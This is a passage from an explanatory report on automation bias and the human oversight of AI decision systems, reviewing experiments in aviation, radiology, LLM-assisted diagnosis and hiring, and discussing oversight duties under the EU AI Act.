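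| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The system's intended purpose and whether it profiles people | High-risk | High-risk |

Carefully reviewing the 600 recommended rejections, at three minutes per CV, would take 30 hours instead of two. Under the GDPR, the British rules and the Californian ones, an employer can honestly avoid the duties by paying for those 28 extra hours. It could also falsely claim that the review took place, but whether that works depends on the records that a regulator or court can obtain.

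The AI Act could make such claims easier to check in the EU. From December 2027, newly released high-risk hiring tools must keep automatic logs, and a well-designed log would record which CVs the recruiter opened before confirming a rejection. An applicant could then use the log, if the employer had not yet deleted it, to argue that the decision was solely automated under the GDPR. If the log instead showed 30 hours of careful work, Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply, but the employer would still have to meet the AI Act's duties on training, monitoring and oversight.

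## What is automation bias, and how strong is it?

The recruiter who confirmed 597 rejections in two hours had little time to examine them. But people also accept wrong outputs when they have the time, information and authority to reject them. The usual definition of automation bias comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes their definition, in which people use a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they accept its answer instead of checking for themselves.

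### Two kinds of error and two related tendencies

A commission error means acting on a wrong output. Suppose the aid-scoring system recommends refusing a family because it used an old tax record. The payslips in the file show the family qualifies, but the caseworker refuses the aid anyway. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the software normally holds a file when two records conflict, but fails to hold one. The caseworker may then approve a file she would have questioned without the software.

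Omission errors are harder to discover afterwards, because a family that is wrongly refused can appeal, but nobody complains about a warning that never appeared. Omission errors may also be more common. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians defer most when a machine advises that a case is normal.

Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. It describes how someone checks the system, whereas automation bias shows up in their decisions. A complacent caseworker can go months without making a mistake if the system makes none during that time.

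Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to discount a machine's output even when it is right. A caseworker might dismiss an accurate score because software produced it, then accept the same assessment from a colleague.

The rate at which someone agrees with a system, like a count of overrides, reveals neither tendency. A caseworker who accepts 95% of the recommendations from a system that is right 95% of the time may have rejected all of the wrong recommendations or none of them.

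### The flight simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Skitka's report on this work for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong and told them that the other instruments were always right.

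Of the 100 events that required a response, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students without the aid overlooked 3% of the events it missed, and students with it overlooked 41%. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

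In the 1999 paper, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it. The paper reports that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but that was true only of the events where the aid failed. The aided students got about 11 more of the 88 routine events right, and about six fewer of the 12 where the aid failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on roughly a fifth of events, though students would probably have relied less on an aid that failed so often. Automation bias can therefore be strong even when a system improves the overall result.

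### Why attention matters

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with an automated one for their attention.

The caseworker in the welfare office has files to read, calls to answer and a queue of applicants. On this account, roughly speaking, she has good reason to spend her attention on that work because the system is usually right. She opens the underlying records less often, or opens them without taking them in. When the system makes a mistake, its score is the only information she has properly considered, so she acts on it even if she doesn't believe the system is infallible.

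The flight experiment supports this. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students who used it put its accuracy at about 82%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so exaggerated faith in the aid can't be the main explanation.

People may also be unaware that they haven't checked. In an experiment reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that airline pilots tended to "remember" cues that they expected to see but that had not been there. A caseworker who sincerely says that she compared the score with the payslip may similarly be wrong.

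### What raises or lowers the bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list causes of automation bias including tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, task complexity and how a screen presents information. The provider controls some of these and the deployer controls others.

People are least likely to catch the errors of a system that rarely makes any. But this does not make an unreliable system safer. Suppose one system makes 25 errors in 500 files and the overseer catches 60% of them, so ten get through. A better system makes one error in 500 files, and the overseer misses it because she has stopped expecting errors. Her detection rate has fallen from 60% to zero, but nine more applicants get the right decision.

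Experience does not eliminate automation bias, which Parasuraman and Manzey found in both novices and experts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often than specialists do. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. The interface can add to this difficulty, as when the recruiter's separate window for CVs made checking harder than agreeing.

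The evidence on whether accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found no significant difference when they told pilots that they would have to account for their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them more careful, or they could have felt responsible because they were already careful people. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce the bias. The effect may therefore depend on what people are held accountable for, which for a caseworker with a daily quota is speed.

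*Check the box!* describes a flight simulator experiment in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. This is a further reason for caution about the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches.

### Telling reluctance from inability

An overseer can let errors through because she can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because she can but hesitates to object. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these two causes.

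Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and three overseers each review all of them.

| Overseer | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Errors that pass | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 of 50 (60%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 20 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Deferential | 15 of 50 (30%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 35 | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| Inattentive | 15 of 50 (30%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 35 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

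The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the overseer objects. It is zero halfway between the two centres, and a higher value means that an output must look more suspicious before she objects.

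Both numbers come from H, the share of wrong outputs she flags, and F, the share of right outputs she flags.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. For the careful overseer, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28, which gives a sensitivity of 1.53 and a criterion of 0.51. For the deferential overseer, z(0.3) is −0.52 and z(0.02) is −2.05, which gives the same sensitivity but a criterion of 1.29. She can tell when the system is wrong as well as her careful colleague can, but she is more reluctant to object.

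The inattentive overseer lets through the same 35 errors as the deferential one, but she does so because she hasn't read the files closely enough. She objects fairly often, though to the wrong files, so encouraging her to speak up would mostly produce more false alarms. A manager who counted only missed errors could not tell the two overseers apart.

Reluctance to flag a file is sometimes reasonable. Suppose each flag sends the file to a colleague for a six-minute check that always finds the right answer. The careful overseer flags 125 files and the deferential one 34. The extra 91 checks take about nine hours and catch 15 more errors, or one for every 36 minutes of work. That is worth the time if an error leaves a family without income, but hard to justify if it only puts a letter in the wrong folder. If each flag instead reversed the decision without a second look, the careful overseer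 would correct 30 errors and create 95 new ones.

Calculating either number requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Experimenters know because they planted the errors, but a welfare office would have to reread a sample of files or insert test cases. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, since a caseworker might have made the same mistake without the software.

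People also sometimes disagree about what the right output would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails if the tool's provider treats anything below 80% of the best group's rate as unfair. A recruiter could still reasonably judge the selection fair, and it would be hard to call that judgment a missed error.

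### Wrong suggestions in X-rays and scans

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

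| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. However, the experiment compared accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, so the difference includes the help that right suggestions gave. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and a product with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway experts, but it does not show how many errors a clinic would make.

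A crossover experiment with knee scans better shows the balance between help and harm. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, to decide whether a ligament had ruptured. They saw a real AI system's diagnosis and confidence level in only one round. Beforehand, the researchers showed them examples of the system's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

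With the AI's help, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 8,000 assisted readings, the AI corrected a clinician's mistake 833 times and led a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis 132 times. Those 132 errors made up 45.5% of all mistakes in the assisted round, a share that is high partly because the AI had removed so many of the other mistakes.

A more informative measure is how often a wrong diagnosis from the AI changed a clinician's mind. In 7.0% of readings, the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it. Clinicians switched to a wrong answer in about a quarter of these cases (1.7% of all readings). When the AI was right and the clinician had been wrong, the clinician switched to the right answer about 97% of the time. The one-quarter figure may overstate the bias, because people don't always give the same answer twice. On scans the AI got wrong,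 clinicians also switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 0.8% of readings, which the AI's advice is unlikely to explain.

The results also allow a rough signal detection analysis that treats all 40 clinicians as one overseer. Their unaided answers differed from 77% of the AI's wrong diagnoses and 12% of its right ones. Once they could see its diagnoses, they rejected 67% of the wrong ones and 0.7% of the right ones. Their criterion rose from about 0.2 to 1.0, so they became far more reluctant to disagree with the AI. But their sensitivity also rose, from about 1.9 to 2.9, because they objected mainly when they had good reason to.

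None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards accepted that the AI had misled them, so a deployer can't measure automation bias by asking its overseers about it. Reading times may reveal more. Clinicians without training in sports medicine cut their average reading time from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds when they had the AI's diagnosis, while the specialists' time barely changed.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the software's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. About 10% of the cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

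### Wrong advice from language models

Language models may make the problem worse, because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the clearest trial so far, which took place in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

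The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Physicians in the second group put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the first group.

These doctors had recent training and did not have to use the recommendations, so the result is hard to blame on ignorance or pressure. But the trial had no group without AI. It only compared doctors given flawed advice with doctors given good advice, so some of the difference may come from the help that good advice provided.

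Other experiments did measure how people performed without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without it. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this is presumably an odds ratio, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a similar pattern among clinicians assessing patients with acute respiratory failure. A standard AI model improved the clinicians' accuracy and a systematically biased one reduced it, HealthDay (2023) reported.

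### When the bias is weak, selective or reversed

Not every study finds that people defer to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. They found no evidence that people do, even in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants.

This doesn't contradict the medical experiments, which made a different comparison. A radiologist who follows a machine's wrong suggestion might just as readily have followed one from a senior colleague. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. The distinction makes little difference to a family wrongly refused aid, but it suggests that replacing the software with a human adviser might not make the caseworker more critical.

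Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find a different problem in their second experiment. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence. In a welfare office, a caseworker could question a low score for one family but accept the same score for another because it confirms a prejudice, and her overall override rate could still look normal.

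The civil servants did not show this pattern. They were tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold in other countries, or in the Netherlands once memories fade.

Automation bias can also be hard to detect in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by those who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the trial found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessment wholesale. But the researchers did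 not plant errors, so the trial can't show how the physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment.

Some professionals rely on AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), half of 50 physicians had access to a language model. They scored 76% on a set of written cases, compared with 74% for the physicians without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Algorithm aversion is one possible explanation. The physicians may also not have known how to question the model, or been unable to tell when it was right.

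The AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias but doesn't mention algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias could lead people to discount sound outputs, which can also harm applicants. In the signal detection example, if a warning turned the deferential overseer into the careful one, she would catch 15 more errors but also question 76 more correct decisions. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, she has to get better at telling wrong decisions from correct ones, for example by having the relevant payslip and the time to read it.

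## Does requiring human oversight improve decisions?

A law can assign someone to oversee a system without ensuring that they can do it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that most oversight policies have this flaw and also do harm by making bad systems look safe.

### Two objections to oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight guidance documents, and ten documents about disputed risk-scoring tools in American courts and child welfare. Twenty of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment of an individual output. In the AI Act, the term also covers monitoring and stopping a system, so Green's critique applies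 most directly to a caseworker reviewing scores.

Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. They defer too much to automated systems (automation bias), and they also often override them when they shouldn't. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial. These judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

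Oversight is difficult partly because of the task itself. A welfare office may buy software because it expects the software to assess cases better than its caseworkers do, and then ask those caseworkers to spot the software's mistakes. Green argues that evaluating a prediction in this way is harder than making one.

The second objection is that an overseer's presence makes a doubtful system easier to defend. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a tool to score reports of child abuse and neglect, said the tool had few if any unintended harmful effects because staff were willing to use their own discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, as long as they used discretion when sentencing. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. Green finds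 this reasoning circular, since a score serves no purpose unless it can change a sentence, and if it can, it has to be good enough to do so.

On this view, an agency that expects its staff to override a tool often should improve the tool or stop using it. Even perfect oversight would not resolve every complaint. If residents object to police facial recognition because it expands surveillance, officers who catch every false match would make the system more accurate without reducing the surveillance.

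### The moral crumple zone

Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the person using it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on someone who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Here, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, notes in its summary of Elish's work that this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

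An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Air France pilots and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber. That car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had failed to watch the road, but Uber had designed the test programme and decided to put one person in the car instead of two.

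Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers for a poor investigation. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not decided to buy software with that record.

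A welfare office could treat a caseworker the same way. If she has 63 seconds to review each recommendation and approves a wrongful refusal, the file will include her name and the time she approved it, but not the name of whoever decided that one overseer was enough.

### Proof before use

Green proposes that before using a system, an agency should have to justify it in writing and then get public approval, which Green calls institutional oversight. Green does not want governments to remove the human overseers and let algorithms decide alone.

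The agency would have to rule out uses that are unacceptable no matter how accurate the system is. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well independent evidence supports the algorithm. The table shows what Green thinks should follow.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
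| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

In the welfare office, checking whether an applicant's income is below a fixed limit takes little discretion, so a reliable program could do it with light supervision. Deciding whether a family's circumstances justify an exception takes a lot of discretion.

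If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, repeating them with practitioners, and monitoring how staff use the system after its release. The public or an elected body would then review the evidence. Green models this review on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, similarly argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

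The AI Act does some of this. It bans certain uses outright, and the city must describe its oversight arrangements in its fundamental rights impact assessment. However, the city does not have to show that its caseworkers catch errors, and it needs no approval to start.

### Are people and AI better together?

The largest test of Green's first objection is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments on human-AI teams published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

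People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which one that was:

| Better performer alone | Combination compared with that performer |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.46 better |
| AI | 0.54 worse |

In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. When the task was to identify birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

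Oversight rules can lead to worse decisions. People who check a system that performs better than they do will, on average, make its results worse, and offices tend to buy systems they expect to outperform their staff.

A later synthesis found the same pattern for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step.

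The legal implications of these averages depend on how decisions would otherwise be made. If a welfare office would otherwise use caseworkers without software, the evidence favours adding the software. This counts against the part of Green's proposal that would keep decisions purely human until research shows a benefit, since that would sometimes mean keeping the worse option. If the office would otherwise let the software decide alone, adding a caseworker may make decisions less accurate.

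Oversight can also be useful without raising average accuracy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three achievements, from least to most demanding: the human takes over when the system fails, the human detects its errors, and the two together perform better than either could alone. The two syntheses tested only the last. Suppose software makes 50 errors in 1,000 aid decisions, and five of them would each leave a family homeless. If an overseer corrects those five but introduces ten small mistakes about payment dates, accuracy falls from 95% to 94.5%, yet most people would prefer the result with oversight.

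In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 study, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on. The 2026 synthesis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

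### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory adviser

As well as accuracy, the AI Act expects overseers to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024).

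The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers within a time limit and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then used the results to train systems that predicted who would be a productive employee or a reliable borrower. The "fair" systems ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" ones used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

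Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair system and a third had a generic one. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, so the warning made no evident difference. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair one did not remove bias over nationality.

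Yet even when the system rated one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion. The system's bias still affected their choices, and their own preferences influenced them about as much with AI as without it. An overseer can therefore often disagree with a system and still pass on its discrimination.

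In its own summary, published in January 2025, the European Commission concluded that oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That is a fair reading, but the experiment doesn't show what trained overseers would do if their job were to look for discrimination. The researchers, like many employers, paid the professionals according to how well their chosen applicants performed, not how fairly they chose.

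In interviews afterwards, some participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A bank could provide both, though feedback on loans is slow and is never available for refused applicants.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

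The best-known evidence on the other side comes from real cases in Allegheny County, where workers at the child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would need to be removed from home was high enough, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

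The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017. The fault created a rare natural experiment, because researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors deliberately.

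Workers overrode the tool in 34% of the cases it marked for mandatory investigation, choosing not to investigate them. When the mark was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time.

They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Later events support their judgment, since the county went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

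The evidence that workers corrected wrongly high scores is weaker. They still investigated 57% of the families whose mandatory mark was a mistake, and below the very highest scores they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations, but others probably put a family through an unnecessary inquiry. Most of the scoring errors were also small.

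The workers had several advantages over the radiologists and students in experiments on automation bias. They heard the call, which the tool did not use, could look up the original records, and had done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped but could not test each one, and they ask whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. Caseworkers who have always worked with scores might not know how to recognize from a file that its score is wrong.

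These results are compatible with the experiments on human-AI teams. People add most when they know something the system does not. A hotline worker does not need to detect a software fault if the caller's account is alarming enough on its own to justify an investigation.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing alone

An override rate is hard to interpret unless someone knows which outputs were wrong, as the researchers in Allegheny County did. Without that knowledge, a rate of 34% isn't good evidence of active oversight, nor is a rate of 3% good evidence of rubber-stamping. For example, if overseers in three offices each override 30 of 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse aid, all three offices have a 3% override rate, whether or not the overridden recommendations were wrong.

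| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | New errors created | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 150 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

Offices A, B and C would all report an override rate of 3%, even though the quality of their oversight differs. Office A has perfect oversight. Office B's overseers are right every time they object but miss most of the errors. Office C would make better decisions without its overseers.

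The override rate does limit how many errors overseers can have corrected. With 30 overrides, they can't have corrected more than 30 recommendations. Combined with a separate audit of the system's accuracy, the rate also shows the minimum share of cases in which they missed errors. If the audit finds that the system is wrong in 15% of cases, an office with a 3% override rate must be letting through errors in at least 12%.

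A high override rate is no more reassuring without such an audit. The American judges who repeatedly overrode recommendations to release defendants used their discretion to jail more people.

### Conditions for effective oversight

If oversight works in some places and fails in others, a law could require the conditions under which it works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four: the means to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the right motivation. Faas and colleagues later used these conditions in their study of test graders. The means to intervene must have an actual effect, so a button that the software ignores doesn't count. Motivation can fail because of indifference, prejudice or a conflicting goal.

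On this account, an overseer with the means, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for reducing the risk. This answers the problem of the moral crumple zone. The caseworker with 63 seconds per file lacks the knowledge to judge most of them, so she is not morally responsible for errors she could not have seen, though whoever set her workload may be. Sterz's group warns that this moral argument does not translate directly into legal liability.

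The conditions also help explain the evidence. Allegheny's workers could override the algorithm and had information of their own. The professionals in the hiring experiment could choose any applicant, but their pay gave them a reason to care more about performance than fairness. An employer creates a similar conflict by asking one recruiter both to find the strongest candidates and to guard against discrimination.

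Sterz and colleagues accept that research on oversight is mixed, but point to cases in which operators caught errors. They also describe ways to use people more selectively. In one, software proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the software acts on it, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. This has produced more accurate decisions for certain tasks.

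The four conditions only partly answer Green. They show that an organisation can remove some causes of the failures. But each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough, so a welfare office could claim to meet all four after a half-day course. Someone would still have to test whether its caseworkers catch errors, as Green had already asked.

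### Distrust built into institutions

Johann Laux, the legal scholar who co-wrote the study of automation bias in the AI Act, accepts much of Green's argument and asks how an institution should work if its overseers are expected to fail sometimes. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and limited terms of office guard against incompetent or self-interested officials, and people can trust the system more because it does not depend on officials being competent and selfless.

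Laux separates overseers who help make a decision, such as the caseworker, from those who review it later, such as an auditor or appeal body. Either kind may lack competence or have bad incentives. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, so the city could change auditors every few years. It could also have several people decide difficult cases together, require written reasons, and let applicants challenge a decision before a separate body.

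These measures have drawbacks. When an auditor leaves after three years, a successor must rebuild their knowledge of the system. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to gain much from combining judgments, which is a problem for the AI Act's rule on biometric matches. If two reviewers disagree, a third could break the tie.

Laux supports testing oversight, but doubts that tests can settle every question about rights. An experiment can show whether caseworkers notice a missing payslip. But to judge whether they treated two different families fairly, evaluators must first decide what fairness requires, and readers may not notice that decision in a report full of figures.

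The practical advantage for the welfare office is that this approach does not depend on one attentive caseworker. If she misses an error, a random audit or an appeal may still reveal it. But auditors and appeal officers must be able to gather their own evidence. An appeal officer who sees only the score and the caseworker's approval has little more information than the caseworker had.

### Oversight for the sake of dignity and responsibility

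Some defenders of oversight think it matters even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate. *Better Together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness, along with the absence of bias. A family refused aid may want someone to consider its circumstances and answer for the decision. A program can't answer for a decision, and according to research that Green cites, people tend to find being judged by software dehumanising.

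The findings on human-AI teams don't undermine this argument, because it doesn't depend on people being more accurate. But it requires the reviewer to pay real attention. The recruiter who confirmed 585 rejections without opening the CVs gave those applicants neither empathy nor considered judgment. Her name was on the file, but she could not have explained why any of them was unsuitable, so she was not answerable in any useful sense.

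Respecting applicants' dignity by giving each case a human decision-maker may also make decisions less accurate, which would harm other applicants. If human review raised wrongful refusals from 40 to 60 in every 1,000 applications, 20 more eligible families would go without aid. People would disagree about whether that is acceptable, but an office should know the figure before it chooses. It might also find a way to respect applicants with less loss of accuracy, such as letting reliable software grant aid automatically and using the time saved to have a caseworker speak to each family before refusing them.

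## What reduces automation bias, and can the law require it?

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the drafting history to explain why lawmakers named only this one.

### Awareness is not the same as reduction

A caseworker whose quota is cut from 100 files a day to 60 will probably follow fewer wrong scores, even if she learns nothing new about automation bias. She could also pass a test on the subject and still approve a wrong refusal at the end of a long day. Read literally, Article 14(4)(b) covers her awareness of automation bias but not her workload.

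Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to read the duty as requiring only notification, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They reject this reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, which would mean little if nobody checked whether the measures worked. They interpret the duty as requiring providers to make automation bias less likely. That is a reasonable reading of the article as a whole, but the subparagraph mentions only awareness, and courts are unlikely to settle the question until some time after the duties begin in December 2027.

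The duty also falls on the provider, which has less influence over automation bias than the deployer. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload, trains the staff and decides what to reward. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty for the causes they control, because Article 26 requires competent, trained and supported overseers. But Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so an authority that wanted to penalise a city for an unrealistic quota would first have to defend that argument.

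A provider that relies on the exemption for minor tasks in Article 6(3) has no duties under Article 14, even if the people using its tool defer to it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

### Proving that bias occurred

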